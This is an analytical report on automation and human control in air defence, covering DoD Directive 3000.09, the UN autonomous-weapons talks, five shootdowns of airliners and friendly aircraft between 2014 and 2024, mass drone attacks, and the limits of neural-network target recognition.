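Unlike the market crash, this was a case of mistaken identification, and identical copies of the program made the same mistake almost everywhere at once. Detections on a thousand computers were no better evidence of a virus than a detection on one, just as two Patriot batteries with the same software could not properly confirm each other's reports. The base rate was also a reason for suspicion, because a file that exists on every Windows computer is very unlikely to be a virus. A program that suddenly finds the same infection on thousands of healthy machines has probably gone wrong. An automatic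 weapon could similarly have a check that stops it from firing if it suddenly detects far more enemies than expected, but a saturation attack would also trigger that check.

McAfee's customers also found out about the fault within minutes, because their computers stopped working. A weapon with a similar fault might appear to work normally for months, until a friendly aircraft happened to fly in a way that triggered the fault.

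### How much is speed worth?

Some critics think the military has exaggerated the value of deciding quickly. Dakota Digital Review's *Limits to Automated & AI-Controlled Military Systems* traces the "more speed" orthodoxy to Boyd's followers. The article argues that speed made sense for fighter pilots, who flew separate aircraft and whose loyalty was almost never in doubt. But an enemy who breaks into one networked machine may be able to take over many, while a traitor on the battlefield can do only local damage. The article recommends keeping more people in control and training them to fight without computers, but accepts highly automated systems where speed is critical.

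Simonetti and Tripodi fear that leaders will use battlefield networks to bypass their staffs and the officers on the spot. A network that lets a squad see the whole battle also lets a general or a president watch the squad and give it orders. Adams expected in 2000 that faster war would push decisions down to individual soldiers, but the same technology can let people in the capital make those decisions, even though they know less about what the soldiers face.

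Avi Goldfarb and Jon Lindsay argued in *International Security* in 2022 that AI makes human judgment more important in war. Machines make predictions easily, but they need good data, and people still have to decide what they want and what risks to accept.

Deciding faster also matters less when the decision is a small part of the operation. In the US Air Force's 2025 trials, software saved about 18 minutes in planning a bomber's mission. If the flight takes five hours, that shortens the operation by only about 6%, though it could still matter if the target is about to move. A faster decision matters much more for the ship with 48 seconds to stop a missile, because identifying the target and deciding to fire take up nearly all of that time.

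The usual reply to the critics is that the enemy will not wait. Klare quotes a 2018 statement by the Congressional Research Service, which advises the US Congress, that the military "could feel compelled to develop" fully autonomous weapons if enemy systems made human approval impractical. This argument is convincing for defence against weapons already in flight, because the attacker determines how long the defender has to respond, but less so for attacks, where commanders can often choose when to begin and can take longer to identify a target that is not about to shoot at them.

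Governments also rely on guesses about how much their rivals will automate. Klare notes that each main power says it must develop these weapons to stop the others from getting ahead, and Kania found that Chinese strategists were studying American plans closely. If each side mistakes the other's forecasts for firm plans, both may automate more than either intended.

### Directive 3000.09

The main American rule is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09. Ash Carter, then deputy defense secretary, issued it in 2012, and Scharre led the group that drafted it, according to Scharre's *NOTEWORTHY* (2023). The directive defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once switched on, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. This definition covers what an air-defence crew would call automatic mode.

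The directive does not require a person to approve each shot. The current version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires designers to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Even people inside the Pentagon have misunderstood this. In 2021 Marc Pelini, an army colonel working on defences against drones, said that policy required a human to authorise the engagement at some point. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* said he was "simply wrong".

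Most new autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before the military can use them. The deputy secretary can waive this review for an "urgent military need", according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061* records that Congress has since passed a law on notification of such waivers.

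A defensive weapon does not need the senior review if operators supervise it, it selects "materiel targets" (objects, not people), and it defends a staffed base or crewed vessel against "time-critical or saturation attacks". It must still pass the ordinary tests, and the people who use it must follow the law of war.

The exemption rests on the best argument for delegation, that people may be too slow to stop such attacks. But whether a weapon qualifies depends on its purpose, not on how well it distinguishes friends from enemies. Patriot would probably have qualified in 2003, and an aircraft counts as an object even when it has people inside.

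Other parts of the directive address identification more directly. A system must work in realistic conditions against an enemy trying to defeat it, and its displays must show its status clearly. Such a display might have helped the officer who ordered the Patriot launchers to "ready" without realising that the system was in automatic mode.

The exemption has grown since 2012. The Department of Defense's original text covered the defence of "manned" installations and vessels, and ruled out selecting humans as targets. The 2023 version also covers the defence of drones, and it lets a networked weapon protect a base from another location. A gun on a ship has to detect only whether something is about to hit that ship. A weapon that defends a distant base depends on data links and on correctly matching tracks from different radars, both of which failed in Iraq. Human Rights Watch (2023), which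 campaigns for a treaty, called the revised directive an inadequate response to the risks.

On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reports that Senator Ruben Gallego asked how the Pentagon would avoid friendly fire. He warned that an enemy might cause such an incident by manipulating a weapon introduced too quickly, hoping that an ally would then expel American forces from its bases. The update was due in early September. The Pentagon does not appear to have published it by early December, so the 2023 rules are probably still in force.

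A U.S. Senate committee approved a bill that would write the review process into law and explain what human judgment requires. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), operators would need a way to intervene, and systems would have to record the data and logic behind each choice of target. The military would also have to keep a central record of failures and near misses.

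Those last two requirements could do a lot of good, because in 2003 Patriot units did not share reports of false tracks, and the battalion that shot down Nathan White had no working data recorder. The draft would also give the Pentagon's test office more to check in a year when the administration had proposed cutting the office's budget by two-thirds.

### Has air defence lowered the standard of human control?

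Bode and Watts (2021), in *Meaning-less Human Control*, argue that the debate about future weapons has neglected those already in service. They catalogued the automated functions of 28 air-defence systems from around the world and examined four systems that had shot down airliners or friendly aircraft. They found that operators had gradually moved from controlling these weapons to supervising them, leaving them with roles that were "minimal but impossibly complex".

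They conclude that decades of such use have created an unspoken norm that a small human role is enough. They fear that this norm will undermine any treaty that demands meaningful human control. In their view, control is meaningful only if operators understand how the system selects targets and where it tends to fail, know enough about the situation, and can question the machine's choice. Operators should also be able to call off an attack.

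What the Patriot crews did in 2003 is good evidence for part of this, because they approved or prepared shots without meeting any of the first three conditions.

The claim about a norm is harder to establish, because a catalogue of functions shows what machines can do, but not how often crews use those functions or what armies consider acceptable. The four systems in the detailed study were also all involved in disasters, so they cannot show how often supervision works. The crew that spared the second F/A-18 had the same type of Patriot system as the crews involved in White's death.

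Militaries have sometimes tightened control too, as the Air Force did with Patriot after White's death. Bode and Watts acknowledge such tactical changes but argue that they have not led anyone to reconsider automation itself. That is true of the US Army, which kept the automatic mode, but keeping it for heavy missile attacks does not mean accepting it everywhere.

Human control was also probably not much better before. The men who tracked aircraft on boards in the early 1950s made every decision themselves, but they worked from old information. On *Vincennes*, people made most of the mistakes.

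Bode and Watts want international law to require new weapons to meet their three conditions. Applied strictly, the third condition would rule out automatic fire by a ship that has 8 seconds to stop a missile, because no one aboard could question the computer's choice in time. The crew could still meet the other two conditions before the attack. Bode and Watts consider control at the moment of use decisive, but for the fastest attacks, the decision to switch on automatic mode may be the only real choice people have.

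The American directive's exemption is public, which weakens their argument because the norm is not entirely unspoken. But the exemption first covered weapons that protect people on the spot and later expanded to cover remote networks and the defence of drones, which supports their argument because it is the sort of gradual change they describe.

### The UN talks

Countries have discussed autonomous weapons under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons since 2014. In 2016, the Congressional Research Service's *Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* set out the main arguments for and against a ban. Opponents said that rivals would not agree to one and that "fully autonomous" was too vague a term for an enforceable ban. Supporters answered that countries had negotiated a ban on blinding lasers despite similar objections.

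The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, wanted negotiations on binding rules to begin by the end of 2026. Before that November's conference in Geneva, Brazil, Austria and five other countries proposed starting them. The conference instead agreed on 21 November to spend two more years "elaborating" a possible accord, without committing to make it binding, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Stanciuc's *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (2026) says Russia blocked formal negotiations, while Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes the outcome to opposition from both Russia and the United States.

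The convention has 128 member countries and makes decisions by consensus, so any one of them could also block an accord in 2028.

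## Airliners and aircraft shot down by ground crews, 2014 to 2024

In five cases between 2014 and 2024, air defenders on the ground shot down an airliner or one of their own side's aircraft, killing 534 people in all. People ordered the shot in at least four of the five. Mistaken identification would therefore still be possible under the rule favored by most of the countries that want a treaty on autonomous weapons, which would keep a person in control of the decision to fire. The cases are a useful comparison with the Patriot shootdowns of 2003 because the weapons in these five were less automated or their crews had little information from outside.

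### Flight 752 and the misaligned launcher

At about 02:00 on 8 January 2020, Iran fired some 22 ballistic missiles at two bases in Iraq that American troops were using, in retaliation for the drone strike that had killed General Qassem Soleimani. Iran expected the United States to strike back, and the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, the military force that protects Iran's government, moved mobile air-defence launchers into positions around Tehran. Global Affairs Canada's *The Downing of Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752* (2021) quotes the head of the Guards' aerospace force, Amir Ali Hajizadeh, as saying that "fingers were hovering over buttons to fire". The United States did not attack that night, but according to Hajizadeh, the air-defence network warned its units of incoming cruise missiles several times.

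Iran kept Tehran's airspace open, although an American cruiser had shot down an Iranian airliner during a similar alert in 1988. Its commanders had judged that there was little risk of mistaking a departing airliner for an attacker. Their only precaution at the airport was to require military approval, from about 04:00, before each flight started its engines. The military approved Ukraine International Airlines flight 752, a Boeing 737 bound for Kyiv, at about 05:55. It took off at 06:12 with 176 people aboard.

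West of the city, a crew was operating a Tor, a Russian-made vehicle that carries a search radar, a tracking radar and missiles with a range of 12 to 16 kilometres. A Tor must be aligned with north to show where a target is coming from. According to the Civil Aviation Organization of the Islamic Republic of Iran's *PS752 Accident Investigation* (2020), the crew misaligned the vehicle after moving it, so every direction on the screen was wrong by 107 degrees.

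The airliner was southeast of the launcher, on a bearing of 143 degrees, and flying northwest. On the screen it appeared roughly west-southwest of the launcher, on a bearing of 250 degrees, and flying northeast, as if it were coming from the direction of Iraq and heading for Tehran.

The Iranian investigators reconstructed what followed, to within about three seconds:

| Seconds after detection | Event |
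|---|---|
| 0 | The operator detects the airliner |
| 25 | He tries to report it to the coordination centre, but the message does not get through |
| 45 | He fires the first missile |
| 63 | The missile explodes near the airliner |
| 75 | He fires the second missile |
| 88 | The launcher records its last contact with the second missile |
| 267 | The airliner hits the ground |

Nobody aboard survived.

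### How much time the operator had

Hajizadeh told a press conference that the operator had "10 seconds to decide". But according to Iran's own timeline, 45 seconds passed between detection and launch, including 20 after the operator tried to report the target.

He could probably have waited longer. If the target was 12 kilometres away when he fired, he had to stop it at least 3 kilometres away, and his missile averaged 700 metres per second, then he could have waited about another 33 seconds against a cruise missile flying straight at him at 245 metres per second. The airliner was flying at only about 140 metres per second, so he would have had a full minute. By waiting, he would have given up the chance of a second shot at a real missile but had more time to reach his commanders.

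The wrong bearing did not affect the speed or height shown on the operator's screen. The airliner was climbing and already about 1,400 metres above the airport. An American Tomahawk cruise missile flies much faster and usually stays within about 100 metres of the ground. The operator therefore probably had evidence that the target was not a cruise missile, although Global Affairs Canada could not establish how precisely this Tor displayed height.

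The other ways of identifying the aircraft were weaker. The airliner's transponder was working, but the Tor may not have been able to get a reply from it, because Russian IFF equipment can use a different frequency band from civilian transponders. Tors can also carry a television camera, which might have shown the airliner's flashing lights in the dark.

Iranian procedure required an operator to hold his fire if he could not reach the coordination centre and had received no order to fire. The operator broke this rule twice, firing a second missile when the radar showed that the target was still flying. Experts told the Canadian team that he could probably have stopped either missile from hitting the airliner by switching off the missile's radar guidance. The first missile took 18 seconds to reach the airliner.

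The rule was sensible, given how many people an error could kill. If the target was either an airliner with 176 people aboard or a missile that would kill 100, firing would reduce expected deaths only if the operator thought the probability of a missile was above 176 in 276, or 64%. If the missile threatened only the crew of four in his own vehicle, the threshold was 98%.

### Where the Iranian and Canadian accounts differ

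Iran denied for three days that a missile had hit the airliner. Its later reports describe four errors: a misaligned radar, a lost message, a wrong identification and an unauthorised launch. Global Affairs Canada accepts most of this account. Its team found that the radar was probably misaligned and that the operator probably mistook the airliner for an attacker. It found no evidence that anyone had planned or ordered the shootdown.

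The Canadian team also blamed the operator's commanders, who had put crews on the highest alert beside an international airport without closing the airspace or warning the airlines. The commanders had access to civilian radar data and the flight's details, but Iran has not shown that anyone passed these to the launcher.

The main factual dispute is about what the radar was doing earlier that morning. According to Iran's final report of 2021, the Tor became misaligned by 105 degrees when the crew moved it 100 metres at 04:54, and it then stayed on standby until 06:07. If so, flight 752 was the first departing airliner to appear on the misaligned screen, and the commanders had only minutes to notice the problem.

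The Canadian team doubted that a crew on the highest alert would leave its radar on standby for over an hour. It added that such a short move does not normally require a new alignment. Four other airliners left the airport between 05:00 and 05:39 on similar routes. If the radar was on, each would have appeared in the wrong place, and the operator should have asked his commanders to identify it. Comparing one of these tracks with the real departures would have revealed the error.

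This is plausible, but it relies heavily on how air-defence units normally work. It also makes the shootdown harder to explain. If the operator saw four airliners coming from the wrong direction and fired at none of them, the misalignment alone can't explain why he fired at the fifth. Losing contact with his commanders might explain it, if they had identified the earlier flights for him.

Hajizadeh suggested that jamming or an overloaded network had blocked the operator's message. The Canadians found no evidence of jamming and thought overload more likely, but they could not confirm that the operator had tried to call at all. Overload should also have affected other launchers, but Iran has not reported that it did.

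Both governments had an interest in the outcome. Iran had reason to confine the blame to one crew, while Canada had lost 55 citizens and was seeking reparations from the Iranian state. The Canadian team used classified intelligence but could not question the crew or examine the launcher's recorders. Canada's accident investigator, the Transportation Safety Board (TSB), had little more access. Iran led the official investigation under international rules, and the TSB's *Air transportation safety investigation A20F0002* describes the Canadian role as receiving and reviewing factual information. Iran's final report excluded the military's conduct from its scope.

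Whether more automation would have saved the airliner depends on how it was programmed. A program that checked speed and height might have rejected the cruise-missile label. An electronic lock requiring a code from the coordination centre would have enforced the rule against firing, but would also have made the launcher useless if the connection failed during a real attack. A program set to fire at any unidentified object approaching from Iraq would have shot the airliner down sooner.

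### A lone Buk launcher in Ukraine

On 17 July 2014 a Buk missile destroyed Malaysia Airlines flight 17 over eastern Ukraine, killing all 298 people aboard. In 2022 a Dutch court found that the launcher and its crew had come from Russia to support separatists fighting the Ukrainian army.

A Buk battalion normally has eleven vehicles, including a command vehicle and a separate radar vehicle, according to *Transcript of press conference JIT MH17 on 8 February 2023* (2023) by the Joint Investigation Team, a group of investigators from the Netherlands and other countries. Photographs, videos and intercepted telephone calls show a single launcher travelling towards the firing site with an escort of ordinary vehicles. The launcher therefore appears to have operated without the battalion's command post and surveillance radar.

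The launcher had its own radar, but using it was risky. The Netherlands Public Prosecution Service's *Investigation into the main scenario* (2020) notes that enemy radar systems can detect a Buk launcher once it is fully ready to fire. The launcher needs at least two and a half minutes to reach that state from the previous stage of readiness. In a full battalion, the radar vehicle can search the sky while the launchers keep their own radars off. A crew working alone has to search with its own radar, so it has a reason to shoot quickly and switch off.

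Less than a minute before the launch, a separatist told a commander by telephone that a "bird" was flying above the clouds, too high to see. The Netherlands Public Prosecution Service doubted that this call caused the error. Nobody has shown that the message reached the crew, and the crew would have had time to act on it only if the launcher was already fully ready. The caller may have meant a Singapore Airlines Boeing 777 passing nearby.

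Just after the crash, Russian and separatist sources announced that the separatists had shot down a Ukrainian military transport, identified in some of the first posts as an Antonov An-26. The prosecutors considered the announcements one of several signs that the intended target was a military aircraft. Flight 17 was flying at about 10,000 metres and 900 kilometres per hour, higher and much faster than an An-26 can fly. If the crew thought they were firing at an An-26, their own radar data should have shown them they were wrong. But the Joint Investigation Team could not identify the crew, so what they thought and who gave the order remain unknown.

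The separatists had wanted a longer-range weapon because the Ukrainian air force had begun flying higher after losing a large transport aircraft in June. That weapon could also reach airliners. The Dutch Safety Board, which investigated the crash, counted 160 airline flights over eastern Ukraine that day before the airspace closed. A crew that knew this would have had strong reason to doubt that a high, fast aircraft flying straight and level was military.

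### Two military aircraft and another airliner

On 17 September 2018 a Syrian S-200 missile shot down a Russian Il-20 reconnaissance aircraft off the Syrian coast, killing 15 people. Syria and Russia were allies, and the Syrians were trying to hit Israeli jets that had bombed targets near Latakia. Their export version of the S-200, a Soviet system from the 1960s, reportedly could not read the Russian aircraft's identification friend or foe (IFF) signals.

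Russia accused Israel of giving less than a minute's warning of the raid and using the Il-20 as cover. Israel replied that its jets were already back in Israeli airspace when the Syrians fired. By Russia's own timeline, the missile hit the Il-20 more than 20 minutes after the bombs fell, so the short warning does not explain the shot. An S-200 missile homes on radar echoes from its target. The crew may have aimed at a jet, and the missile may then have followed the larger aircraft's stronger echo. In that case, the crew identified its target correctly and the missile's guidance failed. After the shootdown, Russia promised Syrian command posts an automated system that would identify Russian aircraft.

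On 27 February 2019, during fighting with Pakistan, an Indian crew at Srinagar air base shot down an Indian Mi-17 helicopter returning to the base. Six airmen and a civilian on the ground died. The head of the Indian Air Force later called the shootdown a big mistake. According to Indian press reports, an inquiry found that the helicopter's IFF was off and that the ground staff and aircrew had not coordinated properly. A helicopter at 230 kilometres per hour takes more than two and a half minutes to fly 10 kilometres, so the crew probably had time to ask the base's air traffic controllers about the aircraft.

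On 25 December 2024, Azerbaijan Airlines flight 8243 had tried twice to land in fog at Grozny, in southern Russia, when explosions outside the aircraft damaged its controls. Russian air defences were fighting off Ukrainian drones at the time. The pilots flew across the Caspian Sea and crashed near Aktau in Kazakhstan, where 38 of the 67 people aboard died. Kazakhstan's preliminary report described holes in the aircraft and pieces of foreign metal lodged in it.

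President Putin apologised within days that the incident had happened in Russian airspace, but did not admit that Russia had caused it. In October 2025 he said that two Russian missiles had exploded about ten metres from the airliner, perhaps by self-destructing, and mentioned a technical fault in the air defences. He argued that a direct hit would have brought the aircraft down on the spot.

The fact that the missiles exploded near the airliner is weak evidence that they were not aimed at it. Many air-defence missiles are designed to explode near the target and spray it with fragments. The Tor missile that struck flight 752 worked this way, and that airliner stayed in the air for more than three minutes afterwards. Azerbaijani sources blamed a Pantsir, a short-range system that can also fire automatically. Russia has not explained who or what chose the target. The Azerbaijani news site Minval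 published an unconfirmed statement, supposedly from a Russian captain, saying that he had fired on orders, which came by telephone because his unit had no wired connection.

### Comparing the five cases

| Case | Time available | Source of identification | Link to the wider air picture | Degree of automation | What failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flight 17, 2014 | Unknown | Unknown, probably the launcher's radar | Apparently none except telephones | Crew fired | Identification; launcher sent without its usual support |
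| Il-20, 2018 | Over 20 minutes after the raid | Radar, without a usable IFF reply | Poor link to Russian forces | Crew fired; missile homed on echoes | Identification between allies, or the missile's guidance |
| Mi-17, 2019 | Probably minutes | Radar; the helicopter's IFF was off | Available at the base, but poorly used | Crew fired | IFF and coordination |
| Flight 752, 2020 | 45 seconds used; more probably available | Radar with the wrong bearing | Lost, according to Iran | Operator fired | Alignment, communications, identification and obedience to the firing rule |
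| Flight 8243, 2024 | Unknown | Unpublished | Unclear | Unclear | Russia admits an unspecified technical fault |

These crews fired manually, but that did not reliably prevent them from misidentifying their targets. Only the crew that shot down flight 752 is known to have fired within a minute of detecting the target, and even that crew could probably have waited longer. Fear of an attack can make a crew hurry when the target's speed does not require it.

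In all five cases, someone outside the air-defence crew knew what the aircraft was. Air traffic controllers were in contact with the three airliners and the helicopter, and the Russian base in Syria knew where its Il-20 was. A computer that passed this information to the air-defence crew could have helped without firing any weapons. However, controllers know the identity of almost every airliner, including those that air-defence crews correctly leave alone, so the fact that others knew does not explain why these five aircraft were hit.

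The five cases also do not show how much a poor link raises the risk, because nobody has published the proportion of all air-defence crews that lack a good one. If links made no difference and half of all crews lacked a good one, the chance that five crews picked at random would all lack one would be about 3%. If nine in ten lacked one, the chance would be 59%, and the five cases would be weak evidence that poor links raise the risk.

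The same gap makes it impossible to compare these crews' error rate with that of the Patriot batteries in 2003. Before flight 752 took off that day, 21 airliners had landed at the airport and nine had left safely, but nobody outside Iran knows how many of them the Tor crew saw and correctly ignored. Armies also rarely publish records of the threats they missed. The defenders around Grozny faced real drones, and a slower check that spared flight 8243 might have let some through.

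## Mass drone attacks and AI target recognition, 2022 to 2026

Adams expected weapons to become too numerous for people to direct. The invasion of Iraq barely tested this prediction, because Patriot crews engaged only nine missiles in a month. Russia and Ukraine now send hundreds of drones at each other in a night. Most are propeller-driven, fly to a fixed target at about the speed of a light plane, and explode there.

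### The largest attacks

Russia held the record for the most drones in a day until June 2026, when Ukraine broke it. The Ukrainian Air Force counted 704 incoming drones and missiles on 6 December 2025, according to Ukrainian News' *Russia launched 14 massive strikes on Ukraine* (2026). The later figures in the table come from Meduza's *Ukraine sends 992 drones at Russia in a single day* (2026), The Jerusalem Post's *Ukraine unleashes record drone barrage on Russia, damages Crimea bridge* and the Associated Press's *Russia says its defenses intercepted over 1,300 Ukrainian drones* (2026).

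| Date | Attacker | Drones |
|---|---|---|
| 6 December 2025 | Russia | 653, with 51 missiles |
| 24 March 2026 | Russia | 948 |
| Mid-June 2026 | Ukraine | 992 shot down |
| 29 October 2026 | Ukraine | 1,254 shot down |
| 15–16 November 2026 | Ukraine | 1,336 shot down |

Russia announces only how many drones it claims to have shot down, so nobody can calculate its interception rate from these figures. Ukraine publishes both the number launched at it and the number it shot down. In one overnight attack, its air force destroyed 390 of 426 drones and missiles, or 92%, according to Hromadske's *Ukrainian air defenses down most Russian missiles and drones overnight*. Ballistic missiles were the main exception. Israel reported a similar pattern in June 2025, when Iran fired about 550 ballistic missiles and 1,000 drones at it in twelve days. By its own count, Israel stopped about 86% of the missiles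 and more than 99% of the drones.

The same attack can include some weapons that are too fast for human direction and others that are too numerous. Ballistic missiles are few, but they leave a crew very little time. A drone flying at 50 metres per second takes ten minutes to cover 30 kilometres, but the crew must also deal with the hundreds behind it.

The Institute for the Study of War's *Russian Offensive Campaign Assessment, August 29, 2026* (2026) notes that Russian attacks can still do a lot of damage when the interception rate is high. At a rate of about 92%, 36 weapons get through in an attack of 426. At the same rate, about 113 would get through in an attack of 1,336.

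### How many targets can a crew handle?

If 1,336 drones arrive over ten hours, one arrives every 27 seconds on average. One officer could not judge them all, but if 200 crews shared the work equally, each would have fewer than seven drones to deal with in the whole night. In practice, drones arrive in bunches, and some crews are overwhelmed while others have nothing to do.

Agner Erlang, a Danish telephone engineer, published a formula in 1917 for the chance that a caller finds every line busy. It works for air defence too. Suppose that *c* crews share their targets, and that *a* is the average number of crews the attack would keep busy if there were no limit. The chance that a drone arrives when all the crews are occupied is

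(*a*ᶜ / *c*!) / (1 + *a* + *a*²/2! + … + *a*ᶜ/*c*!)

In the table, each crew starts with one drone every ten minutes on average and needs three minutes to deal with it.

| | One crew alone | Ten crews sharing targets |
|---|---|---|
| Normal attack | 23% | Under 0.1% |
| Three times as many drones | 47% | 17% |
| Three times as many, handled twice as fast | 31% | 1% |

Sharing targets between crews helps more here than doubling a crew's speed, and doing both nearly solves the problem. A computer can help with both by passing targets to whichever crew is free and by aiming faster, while a person still authorises each shot.

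The formula overestimates the defence by assuming that any crew can reach any drone and that drones arrive at random, when a competent attacker sends them all at one place. It also underestimates the defence, because a drone that gets past one crew often flies over others. About 600 drones flew towards Moscow in the November attack, and the city's mayor said that the defenders shot down most of them a long way from the capital and 191 as they approached it (Associated Press).

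### What the machines do now

Ukraine has automated much of its drone detection. Its Sky Fortress network uses thousands of microphones on poles, each costing about $400 to $500, to pick up the sound of drone engines. Computers combine the reports into tracks and send them to gun crews' tablets, so the crews know where to aim. In 2024 General James Hecker, who commanded the US Air Force in Europe, said crews using the network had shot down 80 of 84 drones in one attack.

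The next step is cueing, or directing a camera, gun or interceptor towards the target. Ukrainian crews increasingly launch small interceptor drones, which a pilot usually flies one at a time by video. The last part of the flight is difficult because both aircraft are small and moving, so some interceptors have software that recognises the target in the video and steers into it. The American Merops interceptor can also use AI to navigate when the enemy jams its communications. People generally still choose the target and decide whether to launch.

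Drones that attack vehicles and soldiers on the ground use similar software. According to CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, the distance at which they can recognise a target has grown from 300 metres to about a kilometre in combat, and autonomous navigation makes a strike three to four times more likely to succeed. The main reason for this automation is jamming, rather than speed or numbers. Jamming tends to cut the radio link just as a drone gets close to its target, and a drone that can finish the attack by itself no longer needs the link.

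At 30 metres per second, a drone covers 300 metres in 10 seconds and a kilometre in 33. If the link fails when the software locks on, locking on from a kilometre away instead of 300 metres triples the time in which someone else may walk up to the target with nobody able to call off the attack.

Air defenders also have to distinguish drones from friendly aircraft that fly similarly. Since 2024 Ukraine has used Yak-52 training planes, with a gunner in the back seat, to hunt drones. A system that treated every slow propeller aircraft as an attacker would endanger those crews. Faster aircraft are also at risk. On 26 August 2024 the pilot Oleksii Mes died when his F-16 crashed during a mass attack, after he had shot down several missiles and drones. Mariana Bezuhla, a member of parliament, said a Ukrainian Patriot had hit him. The air force's commander condemned her for saying so, and no public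 finding has established the cause.

### How a trained program names a target

The software in these systems is usually a neural network, a program with millions of adjustable numbers that engineers tune on examples with known answers. The input may be a photograph, or a chart of how a radar echo changes frequency as rotor blades spin or a bird flaps its wings. The network calculates a raw score *z* for each class it knows, and a formula called softmax turns these scores into shares that add up to 1:

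share of class *k* = exp(*z*ₖ) / (sum of exp(*z*ⱼ) over every class *j*)

Suppose a network can classify objects only as attack drones, light aircraft or birds, and gives one object raw scores of 4, 1 and 0. These scores convert to shares of 93.6%, 4.7% and 1.7%, so the screen shows "attack drone, 94%".

The network has only classified the object, so the 94% is not the chance that it is hostile. Russian and Ukrainian soldiers fly many of the same Chinese quadcopters, and even a perfect picture of one does not show who is flying it. The figure also depends on the mix of objects in the training examples, which may have included a much higher proportion of attackers than the sky does. The same base-rate problem made Patriot's few engagements in 2003 so unreliable.

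The shares must also add up to 100% across the classes the network was trained to recognise. A network trained without examples of hang-gliders still has to divide the full 100% among drones, aircraft and birds when one appears, and it could assign most of that to "attack drone". Engineers can add a test for unfamiliar objects, but they then have to decide how different from the training examples an object must be to count as unfamiliar.

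A network's confidence is often too high, even for the kinds of object it was trained to recognize. Chuan Guo and colleagues at Cornell University found in 2017 that, on one standard set of pictures, a modern network's confidence differed from its accuracy by about 17 percentage points on average. They removed most of this gap by dividing all the raw scores by one number, which they chose using pictures kept out of the training. In the example above, dividing by 2 would lower the confidence from 94% to 74% without changing which class came first. The correction is reliable only while new pictures resemble the ones used to choose the number, and a crew cannot count on that in a war.

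### When the surroundings change

In 2021 Major General Daniel Simpson described an experimental US Air Force program for finding missiles. Its engineers had trained it on pictures of a single missile taken from an oblique angle. It was right perhaps 25% of the time on pictures of several missiles taken from almost directly above, but its own estimate of its accuracy was 90%. An officer who held fire whenever the program's confidence was low would have caught very few of these errors.

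Weather can also make AI target recognition less accurate. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that soldiers of the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps correctly identified a tank 84% of the time. Maven, the Pentagon's system for analysing sensor data and planning strikes, was right about 60% of the time, and its accuracy could drop below 30% in snow.

A network may also have learned to associate an object with its background. If all the tanks in the training pictures are in fields, the network may rely partly on the field to identify a tank. In 2019 researchers from MIT and IBM photographed ordinary household objects at odd angles and in rooms where they did not belong. Leading networks' accuracy was 40 to 45 percentage points lower on these photographs than on a standard test.

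Recognition software has improved a lot since these tests, though armies publish little about the error rates of their current systems. Misidentification is harder to eliminate because the enemy is trying to change what its weapons look like, and CSIS notes that target recognition therefore needs constant new data from the front. CSIS also says the software can detect decoys and camouflage that deceive people, so people are not always better at identifying targets.

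Decoy drones cause a different kind of mistake. Russia mixes cheap foam drones into its attacks, some of them with reflectors that make them look bigger on radar. A crew that takes one for an armed drone has correctly identified it as Russian but misclassified it. The crew wastes an interceptor and some of its time, as the decoy is intended to make it do, but kills nobody on its own side.

### Drones that their own side destroys

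A jammer floods a band of radio frequencies and disrupts every drone that depends on that band, without distinguishing friendly drones from enemy ones. The Royal United Services Institute, a London think tank, reported in 2022 that Russian jamming had disrupted Russia's own communications early in the invasion, and that Russian units had cut back on jamming. Units can agree to leave certain frequencies unjammed at certain times, but enemy drones can then get through on those frequencies too.

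Even without jamming, drone teams interfere with each other's signals. Jakub Jajcay, a former Slovak officer who flew attack drones for Ukraine, wrote in 2025 that up to a dozen teams could compete for a handful of frequencies. His own team hit its intended target on 43% of its flights, though interference was only one reason for the failures. Neither army appears to publish how many drones it loses to its own jammers and guns.

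Forces sometimes destroy their own drones on purpose. In May 2023 Ukrainian air defenders shot down a Ukrainian Bayraktar over Kyiv because it had stopped obeying its operators, and in October 2024 Russia did the same to a large experimental S-70 drone over eastern Ukraine. Both forces identified the drone correctly, and a rule against ever firing at a friend would have hindered them.

Identification friend or foe (IFF) would help with the rest, but it is poorly suited to small drones. The American company Sagetech has built a Mode 5 transponder that weighs about 200 grams. That is acceptable on a drone with a wingspan of several metres, but it is a tenth of the load of a quadcopter that can lift two kilograms. Military transponders also cost far more than a quadcopter. Thousands of drones crash behind enemy lines, and each would give the enemy a secret device unless the transponder erased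 its codes. Answering a radio query would also reveal the drone's position.

Most forces therefore rely on telling each other where they are flying, which is cheap but fails if somebody forgets to pass on the message.

Shooting down a friendly drone usually kills nobody, so *F* in the earlier break-even formula is zero and firing makes sense on very slight evidence. That policy is reasonable when the sky is full of drones, but a crew that has followed it for months will have formed a habit that is dangerous when a friendly helicopter appears.

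### A laser on the Texas border

In late February 2026 the US military used a laser to destroy a "seemingly threatening" drone near Fort Hancock, Texas. Lawmakers told the Associated Press that the drone belonged to Customs and Border Protection, the US border agency (Funk and Toropin, 2026). US officials confirmed the mistake in The War Zone's *Drone That LOCUST Laser Shot Down On Border Was Small* (2026), which identifies the laser as AeroVironment's LOCUST. The Pentagon, the border agency and the Federal Aviation Administration said in a joint statement that the drone was in military airspace, far from any town or airliner, according to a Reuters report carried by The Jerusalem Post.

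Two weeks earlier, the border agency had itself fired an anti-drone laser near Fort Bliss, about 80 kilometres away. That shot hit nothing, according to Associated Press' *US military used laser to take down Border Protection drone, lawmakers say* (2026). Briefly's *The US military reportedly shot down a CBP drone with a laser* says the supposed drone was reportedly a party balloon. That would be compatible with a miss, but the article summarises other outlets' reports, and the balloon claim needs better confirmation.

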